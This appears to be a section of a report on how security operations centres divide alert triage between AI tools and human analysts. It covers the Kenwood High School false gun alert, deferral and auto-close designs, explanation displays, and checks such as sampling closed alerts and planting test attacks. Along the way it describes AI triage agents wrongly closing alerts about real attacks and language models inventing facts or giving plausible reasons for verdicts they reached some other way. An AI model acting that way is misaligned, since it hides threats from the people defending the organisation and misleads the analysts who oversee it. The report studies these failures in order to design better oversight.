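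The default setting had the opposite effect here from the one it had at Target. SentinelOne's software quarantined the installers without waiting for anyone to accept the alert, so 3CX's mistake did not immediately expose those customers. But a customer who believed the alert was false would have had a reason to release the program. When 3CX finally warned its customers, it wrote that antivirus companies had "fortunately" flagged and blocked the program, according to Sonic Internet + Voice's *3CX DesktopApp Security Alert* (2023).

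### Kenwood High School, 2025

Baltimore County's public schools use software from Omnilert that searches camera images for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, the software raised an alert about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who was sitting with friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice and had a bag of crisps.

Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the intended procedure. Trained safety staff at the district's central office review every alert. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody takes further action. School administrators also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for information. The events went as follows:

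- **19:04:** Omnilert's software issues the alert.
- **19:05 to 19:06:** Two school safety officials and a member of the county police review the alert and cancel it.
- **19:17:** The principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station because it is after school hours.
- **19:23:** The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

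Allen recalled seeing about eight police cars and officers pointing guns, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. Police handcuffed and searched him and found only the crisp bag.

Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image and forwarded the false alarm before the district's reviewers saw it, according to Griffin (2025), in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The reviewers caught the error within about two minutes, 11 minutes before the principal contacted the school's officer.

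Maryland's inspector general for education investigated why that decision had no effect. The Baltimore Banner reports that the principal received the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. While zoomed in, the principal overlooked the cancellation, which arrived as another text. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after the police had said that the school grounds were clear.

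This failure occurred in the third routine, activating a response. The analysis had already reached the correct answer, but the principal could still start a police response without it. The software treated the cancelled alert as closed, but the officers had received a new report by telephone. Six minutes passed between the principal's call and the first officer's arrival, which gave another chance to stop the officers through evaluation and correction. Someone in the police department had helped to cancel the alert, but news of the cancellation evidently did not reach the officers in time. According to WMAR, the inspector general also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved.

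Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The more people receive an alert, the more likely it is that someone will miss a cancellation and act on the original message. If each of the 15 had an independent 1 per cent chance of missing it, there would be a 14 per cent chance (1 − 0.99<sup>15</sup>) that at least one would. Most people who missed it would probably do nothing, but one call was enough to bring the police. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts.

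Alerts are normally cancelled. Since 2023 the software has produced thousands, and fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify the police. For almost every alert, the district therefore depends on the cancellation reaching everyone. The inspector general could not verify that administrators had received the in-person training that investigators were told about, because the district provided no attendance records.

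Accounts of what triggered the alert differ. An Omnilert spokesperson said that lighting and other image problems made the crisp bag look like a gun. The inspector general attributed the alert to the position, angle and movement of the student's hand, and found no evidence of racial bias. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. A more accurate detector might have prevented the alert, but it would not have fixed the problem in communicating the cancellation to the police.

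### AI agents that close real alerts

Staff dismissed the alerts at Target and 3CX, and both incidents predate today's AI triage agents. No public incident report from 2025 or 2026 appears to describe in reliable detail how such an agent closed or downgraded an alert about a real attack on a working organisation. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that this has not happened. Agents repeatedly closed or downgraded alerts about attacks in benchmarks and simulations. Turcotte and colleagues also estimated an error rate for AACT, an older kind of system that closes alerts at Sophos, which would imply thousands of wrong closures in six months.

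When software closes an alert, nobody reads it, so these failures are hard to see. The organisation has to discover the attack in some other way and then search old records for the alert. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Schneier's *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (2014), Target did this only after the Justice Department had contacted it. A SOC may have deleted the logs by then, or may never have stored the evidence the agent consulted. Investigators can run the agent again, but a language model may give a different answer, especially if the vendor has updated it.

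Many wrong closures also do no visible harm. An attack often sets off several alerts, and analysts who receive one may stop the attack without learning that the AI had closed another. Even when an attack succeeds, the victim and the vendor both have reasons to keep the details private. Target, for example, faced dozens of potential class actions within months of its breach. The public learned about the Minneapolis decision largely because Bloomberg's reporters spoke to more than ten former employees. If an AI closes an alert automatically, there may be no employee who remembers it.

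### Mechanisms and rates

The three cases came to public attention because something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often the response to an alert fails. Calculating that rate would require the number of occasions on which the same failure could have occurred. At 300 events a day, Target's analysts would have judged about 5,400 in the 18 days between the break-in and the first FireEye alert. Nobody has published how many of those judgments were right, or how many other attacks the team stopped. Baltimore County's officials say that Omnilert's software has helped to prevent bad outcomes, but they do not describe those cases in their public statement.

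Knowing the outcome also makes the decisive alert look more obvious than it was. The Bloomberg passage Schneier quotes calls Target's alarms "impossible to miss", but an analyst in Minneapolis saw them among other events, without knowing which would matter. To test this fairly, researchers could give other analysts the whole queue from that day, with the same information and time, and count how many chose the right alert.

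The Kenwood case is still enough to show that a correct human review does not always prevent a wrongful response, even if such reviews rarely fail to take effect. Incidents can also help a SOC decide what to test. A school district could issue practice alerts, cancel them and measure how many recipients know about the cancellation a minute later. A software company could check whether its usual scanner detects malware that is new to it. Because the number of trials is known, these tests can produce rates, which the incidents cannot.

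## Ways to divide the work between AI and operators

A SOC that adopts an AI tool has to decide which alerts the tool may settle alone and which a person must see. There are four main arrangements:

- A person reviews every alert, sometimes starting from an AI draft.
- The AI ranks the alerts, and a person reviews all of them in that order.
- The AI closes the alerts it judges benign, and a person reviews the rest.
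- The AI decides the cases it is sure of and hands the others to a person, which researchers call learning to defer.

### The same 100 alerts

Suppose that 100 alerts arrive, of which 10 are real threats. An analyst takes ten minutes over each alert, recognises 90 per cent of the threats and wrongly escalates 5 per cent of the harmless alerts. These rates are close to those that Kersten and colleagues measured for junior analysts who followed a structured process. The AI judges the alerts as follows:

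| AI's verdict | Real threats | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, sure | 5 | 0 |
| Malicious, unsure | 3 | 9 |
| Benign, unsure | 1 | 7 |
| Benign, sure | 1 | 74 |

The AI therefore flags 8 of the 10 threats and 9 of the 90 harmless alerts. These figures are invented, and threats are much more common here than in most unfiltered queues. The example also assumes that the analyst's accuracy does not depend on the AI's verdict, the length of the queue or the rarity of threats. The next table gives the average result over many such batches.

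| Arrangement | Alerts a person reads | Analyst's time | Threats escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person reviews everything | 100 | 16.7 hours | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| AI ranks, person reviews all | 100 | 16.7 hours | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| AI closes benign verdicts | 17 | 2.8 hours | 7.2 | 0.5 |
| AI hands over unsure cases | 20 | 3.3 hours | 8.6 | 0.8 |

Learning to defer takes half an hour more than auto-closing and escalates 1.4 more threats. Most of the gain comes from the threat that the AI classified as benign with low confidence, which now reaches the analyst. The rest comes from the five threats that the AI identified with high confidence, which are now escalated without review by an analyst, who would have dismissed one in ten. Full review escalates another 0.4 threats but takes about 33 extra hours for each additional threat.

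This advantage depends on the AI being unsure about the alerts it would otherwise get wrong. If it handed over 20 alerts at random and decided the others itself, it would still escalate 8.2 threats, but also 8.1 harmless alerts.

### A person reviews every alert

In this arrangement, an AI triage agent may gather evidence and draft a verdict, but a person decides every case, so the AI saves time only by speeding up each review.

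The typical error is approving a wrong draft. In Microsoft's trial, analysts caught only 54 per cent of attacks when they saw a false "not malicious" verdict. At that rate, the analyst in the example would escalate 8.3 threats instead of 9.0.

### The AI ranks and a person reviews

Ranking helps the analyst escalate more threats when there isn't time to finish the queue, but it saves no time when there is. Suppose the analyst has 500 minutes, enough for half of the 100 alerts. An analyst who took them in random order would escalate 4.5 threats on average. Starting with the AI's malicious verdicts and then taking its low-confidence benign verdicts would raise the average to 8.4.

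Microsoft's Queue Assistant, part of its Defender security product, works this way. Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim (2026), in *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale*, describe its method. The tool ranks incidents, which are groups of related alerts, and treats each incident as a list of components. A component may be the detector that raised an alert, the attack technique or the presence of an especially important machine. For an incident of average length, the score is

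Σ λ × log[(*N* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1)] × 3*f* ÷ (*f* + 2)

where the sum runs over the different components. *N* is the number of incidents in the past 30 days, *n* is the number that contained the component, and *f* is how often the component occurs in this incident. Rare components therefore count for more, while repetition soon stops helping: ten occurrences count only two and a half times as much as one. Security researchers set the multiplier λ, between 0.1 and 2, mainly to reduce the weight of components that are rare but unimportant.

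To test the ranking, security researchers read the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing the tool's scores and picked the incidents that most needed attention. On average, 92.8 per cent of the tool's top ten were also in the researchers' top ten. Sorting the queue by severity gave 52.1 per cent, and sorting it by order of arrival gave 13.7 per cent. Without the hand-set multipliers, the tool's figure was 79.3 per cent, so a good part of its success came from human knowledge.

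The results from daily use are harder to interpret. Users kept the tool's order in 97.4 per cent of 354,403 sessions, but that order was the default, and people seldom change defaults. They also opened the details of incidents in the tool's top ten more often than those of the ten that would have come first if sorted by severity, perhaps because the tool listed its own choices first. Freitas and colleagues say neither result is causal evidence of higher productivity.

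An attacker who avoids the heavily weighted signals could stay at the bottom of the list, which an overloaded analyst never reaches. A component that has never occurred before also adds nothing to the score until a later round of the tool's daily training includes it, so a new sign of attack may at first count for less than a familiar one.

Queue Assistant does not judge whether an incident is real, close it or choose a response. Other vendors delegate more to AI. Sophos, for example, lets AACT close alerts.

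### The AI closes benign alerts

In the example, auto-closing removes two threats before the analyst sees them, and the analyst dismisses another 0.8 on average from those that remain.

Designers of such filters usually try to remove as many alerts as possible while staying within a limit on missed threats. Ndichu and colleagues put the usual limit in production systems at under 2 per cent of real threats. The AI in the example misses 20 per cent, so by this standard it should not close alerts. AACT reported an estimated miss rate within the limit, but the estimate relied on analysts' decisions. In the simulation by Canale, language models closed between 21 and 31 of the 59 alerts that showed them evidence of an attack, far above the limit.

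A SOC can lower the risk by letting the AI close only the alerts it classifies with high confidence. In the example, the AI would close 75 alerts instead of 83. The analyst would spend another 80 minutes on the eight extra alerts, and the number of threats escalated would rise from 7.2 to 8.1.

### Learning to defer

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) cites Madras and others (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) on systems that either decide a case or pass it to an expert. The simplest version sends the expert every case in which its confidence is below a fixed level. Other versions use a second model that learns when to use the first model's decision and when to send the case to a person.

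*Adaptive alert prioritisation in security operations centres via learning to defer* (Jalalvand, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applied both versions to SOC alerts. Four classifiers voted on whether an alert was critical, high, medium, low or normal. The fixed version accepted a priority if at least three classifiers agreed, and otherwise deferred to the analyst. In the learned version, a program decided when to defer and adjusted its policy based on the analyst's answers.

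The simulation covered 12 weeks, with an average of 400 alerts an hour. A single analyst had 48 minutes of each hour for reviews, which took 1 to 4.5 minutes each, so the analyst could review at most 48 alerts an hour. The table shows results for critical alerts in two public datasets.

| | UNSW-NB15 | CICIDS2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Right priority, AI alone | 84% | 62% |
| Right priority, fixed version | 86% | 60% |
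| Right priority, learned version | 98% | 100% |
| Critical alerts the learned version processed in time | 99.7% | 63% |

The accuracy figures for the two deferral versions cover only the alerts they processed before the analyst's time ran out. In CICIDS2017, the other 37 per cent of critical alerts kept the priority that the AI had given them. If these are included, the learned version's accuracy falls from 100 per cent to about 86 per cent, which is still much better than the fixed version's accuracy of about 60 per cent.

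The fixed version also shows that this arrangement fails when the classifiers are confidently wrong. The simulated analyst never made an error, because it used the dataset's own labels. Yet the fixed version assigned the wrong priority to about 40 per cent of the critical alerts it processed in CICIDS2017. This could happen only when at least three of the four classifiers agreed on a wrong answer, so the system did not consult the analyst.

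Jalalvand and colleagues suggest saving analysts time by exempting normal alerts from the learned deferral. In a live queue, nobody knows in advance which alerts are normal, so this would mean trusting the AI's "normal" verdicts unchecked. Ndichu and colleagues place the Jalalvand study in the weakest of their three grades of evidence because its feedback was simulated.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* explains that a live system would receive human feedback only on the cases it passes to analysts. If it confidently closes a certain kind of attack, no analyst corrects it, so nothing lowers its confidence. A SOC therefore needs to review some of the cases that the AI did not hand over.

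### Autonomy by task and risk

A SOC can divide the work differently for different tasks. In *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) propose five levels of autonomy, from manual work to fully autonomous AI. The level depends on how complex the task is, how important the affected business operation is and how much trust the decision requires. The same tool might summarise reports without approval but need an analyst's consent before isolating a server. The team illustrated the framework with a ChatGPT-based assistant in a simulated SOC, so the reported benefits still need testing in a working one.

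In *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration For Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*, Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues divide security operations into 29 functions and classify each by its mental demands: whether it needs fast or slow thinking, how much attention it takes, and whether it requires one person or several. Very few functions combine fast thinking, little attention and a single person, which they consider the best conditions for automation. They add a thirtieth function, supervising and configuring the AI agents, which is new work for people.

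The two approaches can give different answers. Yaich and colleagues consider carrying out cyber actions a strong candidate for automation because it demands little thought. But a task that is easy for a person, such as disconnecting a hospital server, which may take one click, can still do serious harm if it goes wrong. Their advice is safer if a person has already chosen the action, and they assign that choice to human teams.

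A simple rule takes account of the harm: AI may act alone only where the action is reversible and affects little. This rule comes from reasoning about costs, not from an experiment. Let *q* be the probability that the AI is right, *W* the harm from a wrongful action, and *D* the harm an attack would do while the AI waited for approval. Acting immediately is better on average if

(1 − *q*) × *W* < *q* × *D*

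If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, it should act alone when a wrongful action would do less than nine times as much harm as waiting. However, a SOC rarely knows how likely the AI is to be right about a new kind of attack, and the AI may be confident and wrong. Limiting the harm a wrongful action can do protects the organisation even when the SOC overestimates the AI's accuracy.

Blocking one outside web address for an hour usually satisfies the rule. Moving a file to quarantine may also satisfy it, but deleting the file does not. The effects of an action also depend on where it is taken. Locking an account is easy to undo, but in a hospital it may stop a doctor from opening a patient's records at a critical moment. The effects of many small actions can also add up, so a SOC could limit how many the AI takes in an hour without a person's approval.

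The rule needs another condition, because an action is reversible in practice only if someone is likely to discover the error in time. An analyst can reopen a wrongly auto-closed alert in seconds, but only after noticing the mistake, and the attack continues in the meantime.

### Confidence scores and the cost of errors

An analyst who sees that an alert is "15 per cent likely to be malicious" may reasonably think of it as harmless. Whether to close it depends on what each mistake would cost. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes displaying confidence together with a recommendation based on those costs. If *p* is the probability that the alert is malicious, closing it has an expected cost of *p* × the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is cheaper when *p* is above

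cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for sending an alert to an analyst is 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent. An alert with a 15 per cent score should therefore go to an analyst, even though it is probably harmless.

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 15 in 100 alerts with a score of 15 per cent are malicious. Many models' scores are systematically too high or too low. Statistical methods can correct this, but a correction based on test data with many attacks will make scores too high in a queue with few.

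The study compared three displays on the UNSW-NB15 dataset. The first escalated alerts at 50 per cent. The second used uncorrected scores and escalated at 70 per cent, to represent analysts who wait until the AI seems confident. The third, the proposed display, used corrected scores and the 9 per cent threshold. It reduced the total cost of errors by orders of magnitude, according to the abstract, while the 70 per cent display increased missed attacks.

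The simulation used the thresholds in place of human analysts, and a lower threshold is almost certain to miss fewer attacks. The proposed display also had a safety rule that escalated any alert scoring between 45 and 55 per cent, even if it was below the threshold. This rule can never change a decision when the threshold is 9 per cent, because all those alerts are already above it.

The harm from a false alarm also varies during a shift. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* points out that passing a case to an expert when the experts are busy makes other cases wait. If a false alarm became five times as harmful in a crowded hour, the threshold would rise from 9 to 33 per cent. A fixed threshold would send analysts too many cases at busy times or too few at quiet ones.

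Triage can become pointless when the estimated cost of a missed attack is very high. If a missed attack is estimated to cost 100 times as much as a needless escalation, the AI should escalate any alert whose probability of being real is above a threshold of just under 1 per cent. In a queue where 1 per cent of alerts are real, it would then have to escalate every alert for which it had no useful evidence.

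### Explanations for different roles and workloads

How much explanation helps an analyst depends on the job and the time available. *Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts on four continents. Participants wanted to know the reasons for a verdict and preferred context to a bare result on a dashboard.

The team's proposed framework, also called CORTEX, has no connection with the triage system in *CORTEX*. It adjusts explanations in three ways:

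- **Role:** a tier 1 analyst sees a short summary and a suggested action, while a tier 3 analyst can open technical logs and details of the model.
- **Urgency:** during an active data theft, the explanation is brief, and the fuller history becomes available for the later investigation.
- **Load:** the software records which panels an analyst opens or skips and adjusts what it shows next time.

Rastogi and colleagues use the term "explanation friction" for a mismatch between an explanation and the situation, such as a long technical text when someone has seconds to decide. They suggest measuring it by longer handling times and repeated requests for clarification. They also propose that each role has a best level of detail, below which analysts become sceptical or confused and above which they slow down.

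In surveys and interviews, participants said they would accept a less accurate AI if its explanation seemed relevant and supported by evidence. This is reasonable if the explanation helps them find the AI's mistakes, but a plausible explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. Surveys and interviews cannot show which effect is larger because they don't measure how often people are right.

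Shorter explanations for tier 1 analysts carry a similar risk. Rastogi and colleagues themselves warn that junior analysts might put blind faith in an authoritative explanation they do not fully understand. A summary without evidence gives them even less to check. Adapting explanations to what analysts skip could make this worse, since an analyst who stopped checking the logs would gradually see fewer of them. A safer design could show the main evidence every time and adapt only the rest.

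How the software produces the explanation also matters. Queue Assistant displays the components that contributed most to an incident's score, so its explanation is part of the calculation. A language model can instead write a convincing reason for a verdict it reached in some other way. All 17 customers who answered Microsoft's survey said Queue Assistant's displayed components helped them understand the score, although only ten said without reservation that the scores reflected priority.

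### Structured analysis with tier 1 analysts

Another option is to give analysts a better method instead of a verdict. In Kersten and colleagues' experiment, the 13-step process raised recall from 66 to 89 per cent without increasing false positives. The written comments suggest that recall rose because analysts without the process often closed an alert after a single check. One dismissed a real attack because the connection contained fewer than 50 packets, a limit that came from password-guessing alerts and was irrelevant here.

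Another real attack set off a JA3 alert, a type that produces many false alarms. Two analysts who weren't using the process dismissed the alert for that reason. One who was using it remarked that "JA3 is never interesting for us" but escalated the alert after looking at related alerts, as the process required.

The result needs confirmation. The first five recruits learned the process and the next five formed the comparison group, so the assignment was not random. The first group also received extra training, which alone may have helped. All the inserted attacks involved malware, and the researchers did not measure whether the process took longer.

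Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) later turned the process into software in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*. They first listened to five junior analysts think aloud during 400 investigations. The analysts looked for surrounding or earlier alerts in only 48 per cent of them. The team then added a panel to the SOC's alert system, with a tab for each of the four stages. The panel filled in simple facts, ran prepared searches when the analyst clicked on them, and let the analyst tick off completed steps, but it did not give a verdict.

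About a year after the first group, four other junior analysts used the panel in 36 investigations.

| | Without the panel | With the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts: looked for other alerts | 50% | 100% |
| Attack alerts: median number of actions | 8 | 5.5 |
| Harmless alerts: looked for other alerts | 48% | 75% |
| Harmless alerts: median number of actions | 4 | 4 |

With the panel, analysts collected more kinds of evidence on attack alerts and took fewer actions. The panel saved no actions on harmless alerts and sometimes prolonged the work. One analyst found that no connection had succeeded, which was enough to dismiss the alert, but kept investigating the attacker's address. The team suggests that software should handle such trivial alerts automatically.

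The field study counted actions and did not measure time or accuracy. Together, the two studies make a reasonable case for having software gather evidence in a fixed structure and a person judge it. A triage agent could fill in the same panel, but it might invent facts, which the prepared searches would not do.

### Sampling closed alerts

A SOC that lets AI close alerts can ask analysts to review a random sample of them. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 closed alerts is a real threat. The chance of finding at least one in a sample of *n* is

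1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>

For a 95 per cent chance, *n* must be at least 2,995. This assumes that reviewers recognise every threat, so the sample must be larger if they miss some.

| Reviewer's recall | Alerts to sample | Time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,995 | 499 hours |
| 89% | 3,365 | 561 hours |
| 54% | 5,547 | 925 hours |

The last row uses the recall that Microsoft's participants achieved when they saw a false "not malicious" verdict. Hiding the AI's verdict from reviewers could therefore save hundreds of hours. Mixing the sample into the ordinary queue would also help, since a reviewer who knows the AI has closed all these alerts will expect to find nothing.

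Finding one threat proves that the AI misses some, but gives only a rough idea of how many. If a perfect reviewer found three in a sample of 3,000, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 340. Finding none would suggest that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. At a centre that closes 900 alerts a day, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 could still mean nearly one missed threat a day.

It is easy to confuse the share of closed alerts that are real threats with the share of real threats that the AI misses. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 alerts are real, and the AI closes 60,000 alerts, including 2 per cent of the real ones. It has then closed 20 real threats, or 1 in every 3,000 closed alerts. A SOC would have to sample nearly 9,000 closed alerts for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one real threat.

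Sophos has used samples in live operation, and Turcotte and colleagues used them to estimate AACT's error rate. This shows that sampling is practical, but not whether it reduced missed attacks. A SOC could also sample more heavily where the AI's confidence is lower or a missed attack would do more harm, provided it corrected for the uneven sampling when estimating the overall error rate.

### Planting test attacks

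Testing with planted attacks requires a much smaller sample because every one is a known threat. If the AI wrongly closes 2 per cent of attack alerts, 149 independent tests give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error. The same tests can also show whether analysts dismiss the alerts that the AI passes on.

Kersten and colleagues' 2023 experiment shows how to make such tests realistic. The researchers took recordings of real malware traffic, changed the victims' addresses to unused ones in the monitored network, and fed the traffic to the SOC's sensors. The sensors raised alerts as usual, but no real machine was at risk. Ten attacks produced 22 alerts, but alerts from the same attack should not count as independent tests, because the AI may miss them all for the same reason.

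The analysts in that experiment worked in a copy of the SOC's system, and each batch of 20 alerts contained an attack. The results therefore do not show how staff would respond to a planted attack during an ordinary shift. In live use, someone outside the shift would have to know which alerts were tests and stop any response that might interrupt real work. Tests also include only the attacks that testers think of, so random samples are still needed.

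### Deciding before seeing the verdict

Analysts could also record their own decisions before the software reveals the AI's. They could then change their minds, but the SOC would know what they had thought independently. When an analyst and the AI disagreed, another analyst could review the alert.

Microsoft's trial offers only indirect support for having analysts decide before they see the AI's verdict. Analysts who never saw the verdicts caught more of the attacks the AI had mislabelled than those who did. But nobody in the trial decided first and then saw the verdict, so some might still have abandoned a correct answer after seeing it. A SOC should treat this safeguard as untested in its own setting.

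Having analysts decide before they see the AI's conclusion also removes much of the time saving, because they have to complete each investigation without it. A SOC could require this for only one alert in ten, chosen at random. The AI could still supply raw evidence for those alerts, as long as the evidence did not reveal its conclusion.

### Feeding corrections back

When a review reveals a mistake, the SOC should reopen the alert, search for similar alerts that the AI has closed, and find out whether a detection rule, an exclusion or the model caused the error. If an exclusion hid the attack, the SOC should narrow or remove it. Maintainers of the public SigmaHQ rules seldom reconsidered exclusions, and giving every new exclusion an expiry date would force the SOC to do so.

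Corrections can also spread errors. Jalalvand and colleagues' system stores the analyst's decisions and applies them to later alerts with matching features, without another review. This saved work in a simulation where the analyst was always right. In a real SOC, if an analyst wrongly marked one alert "normal", the system could do the same to every later match, so stored decisions should expire and some matches should still go to a person.

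Microsoft has built a more cautious form of feedback for Queue Assistant but has not switched it on for customers. An analyst could ask to see a component more or less often, and each request would change the component's weight slightly. Six requests in the same direction would double or halve the weight, after which further requests would have no effect. These limits would stop a few mistaken clicks from burying a whole type of incident. Freitas and colleagues' main evaluations left this feature out, so it is still unclear whether it would improve the ranking or gradually hide attacks that analysts had learned to dismiss.
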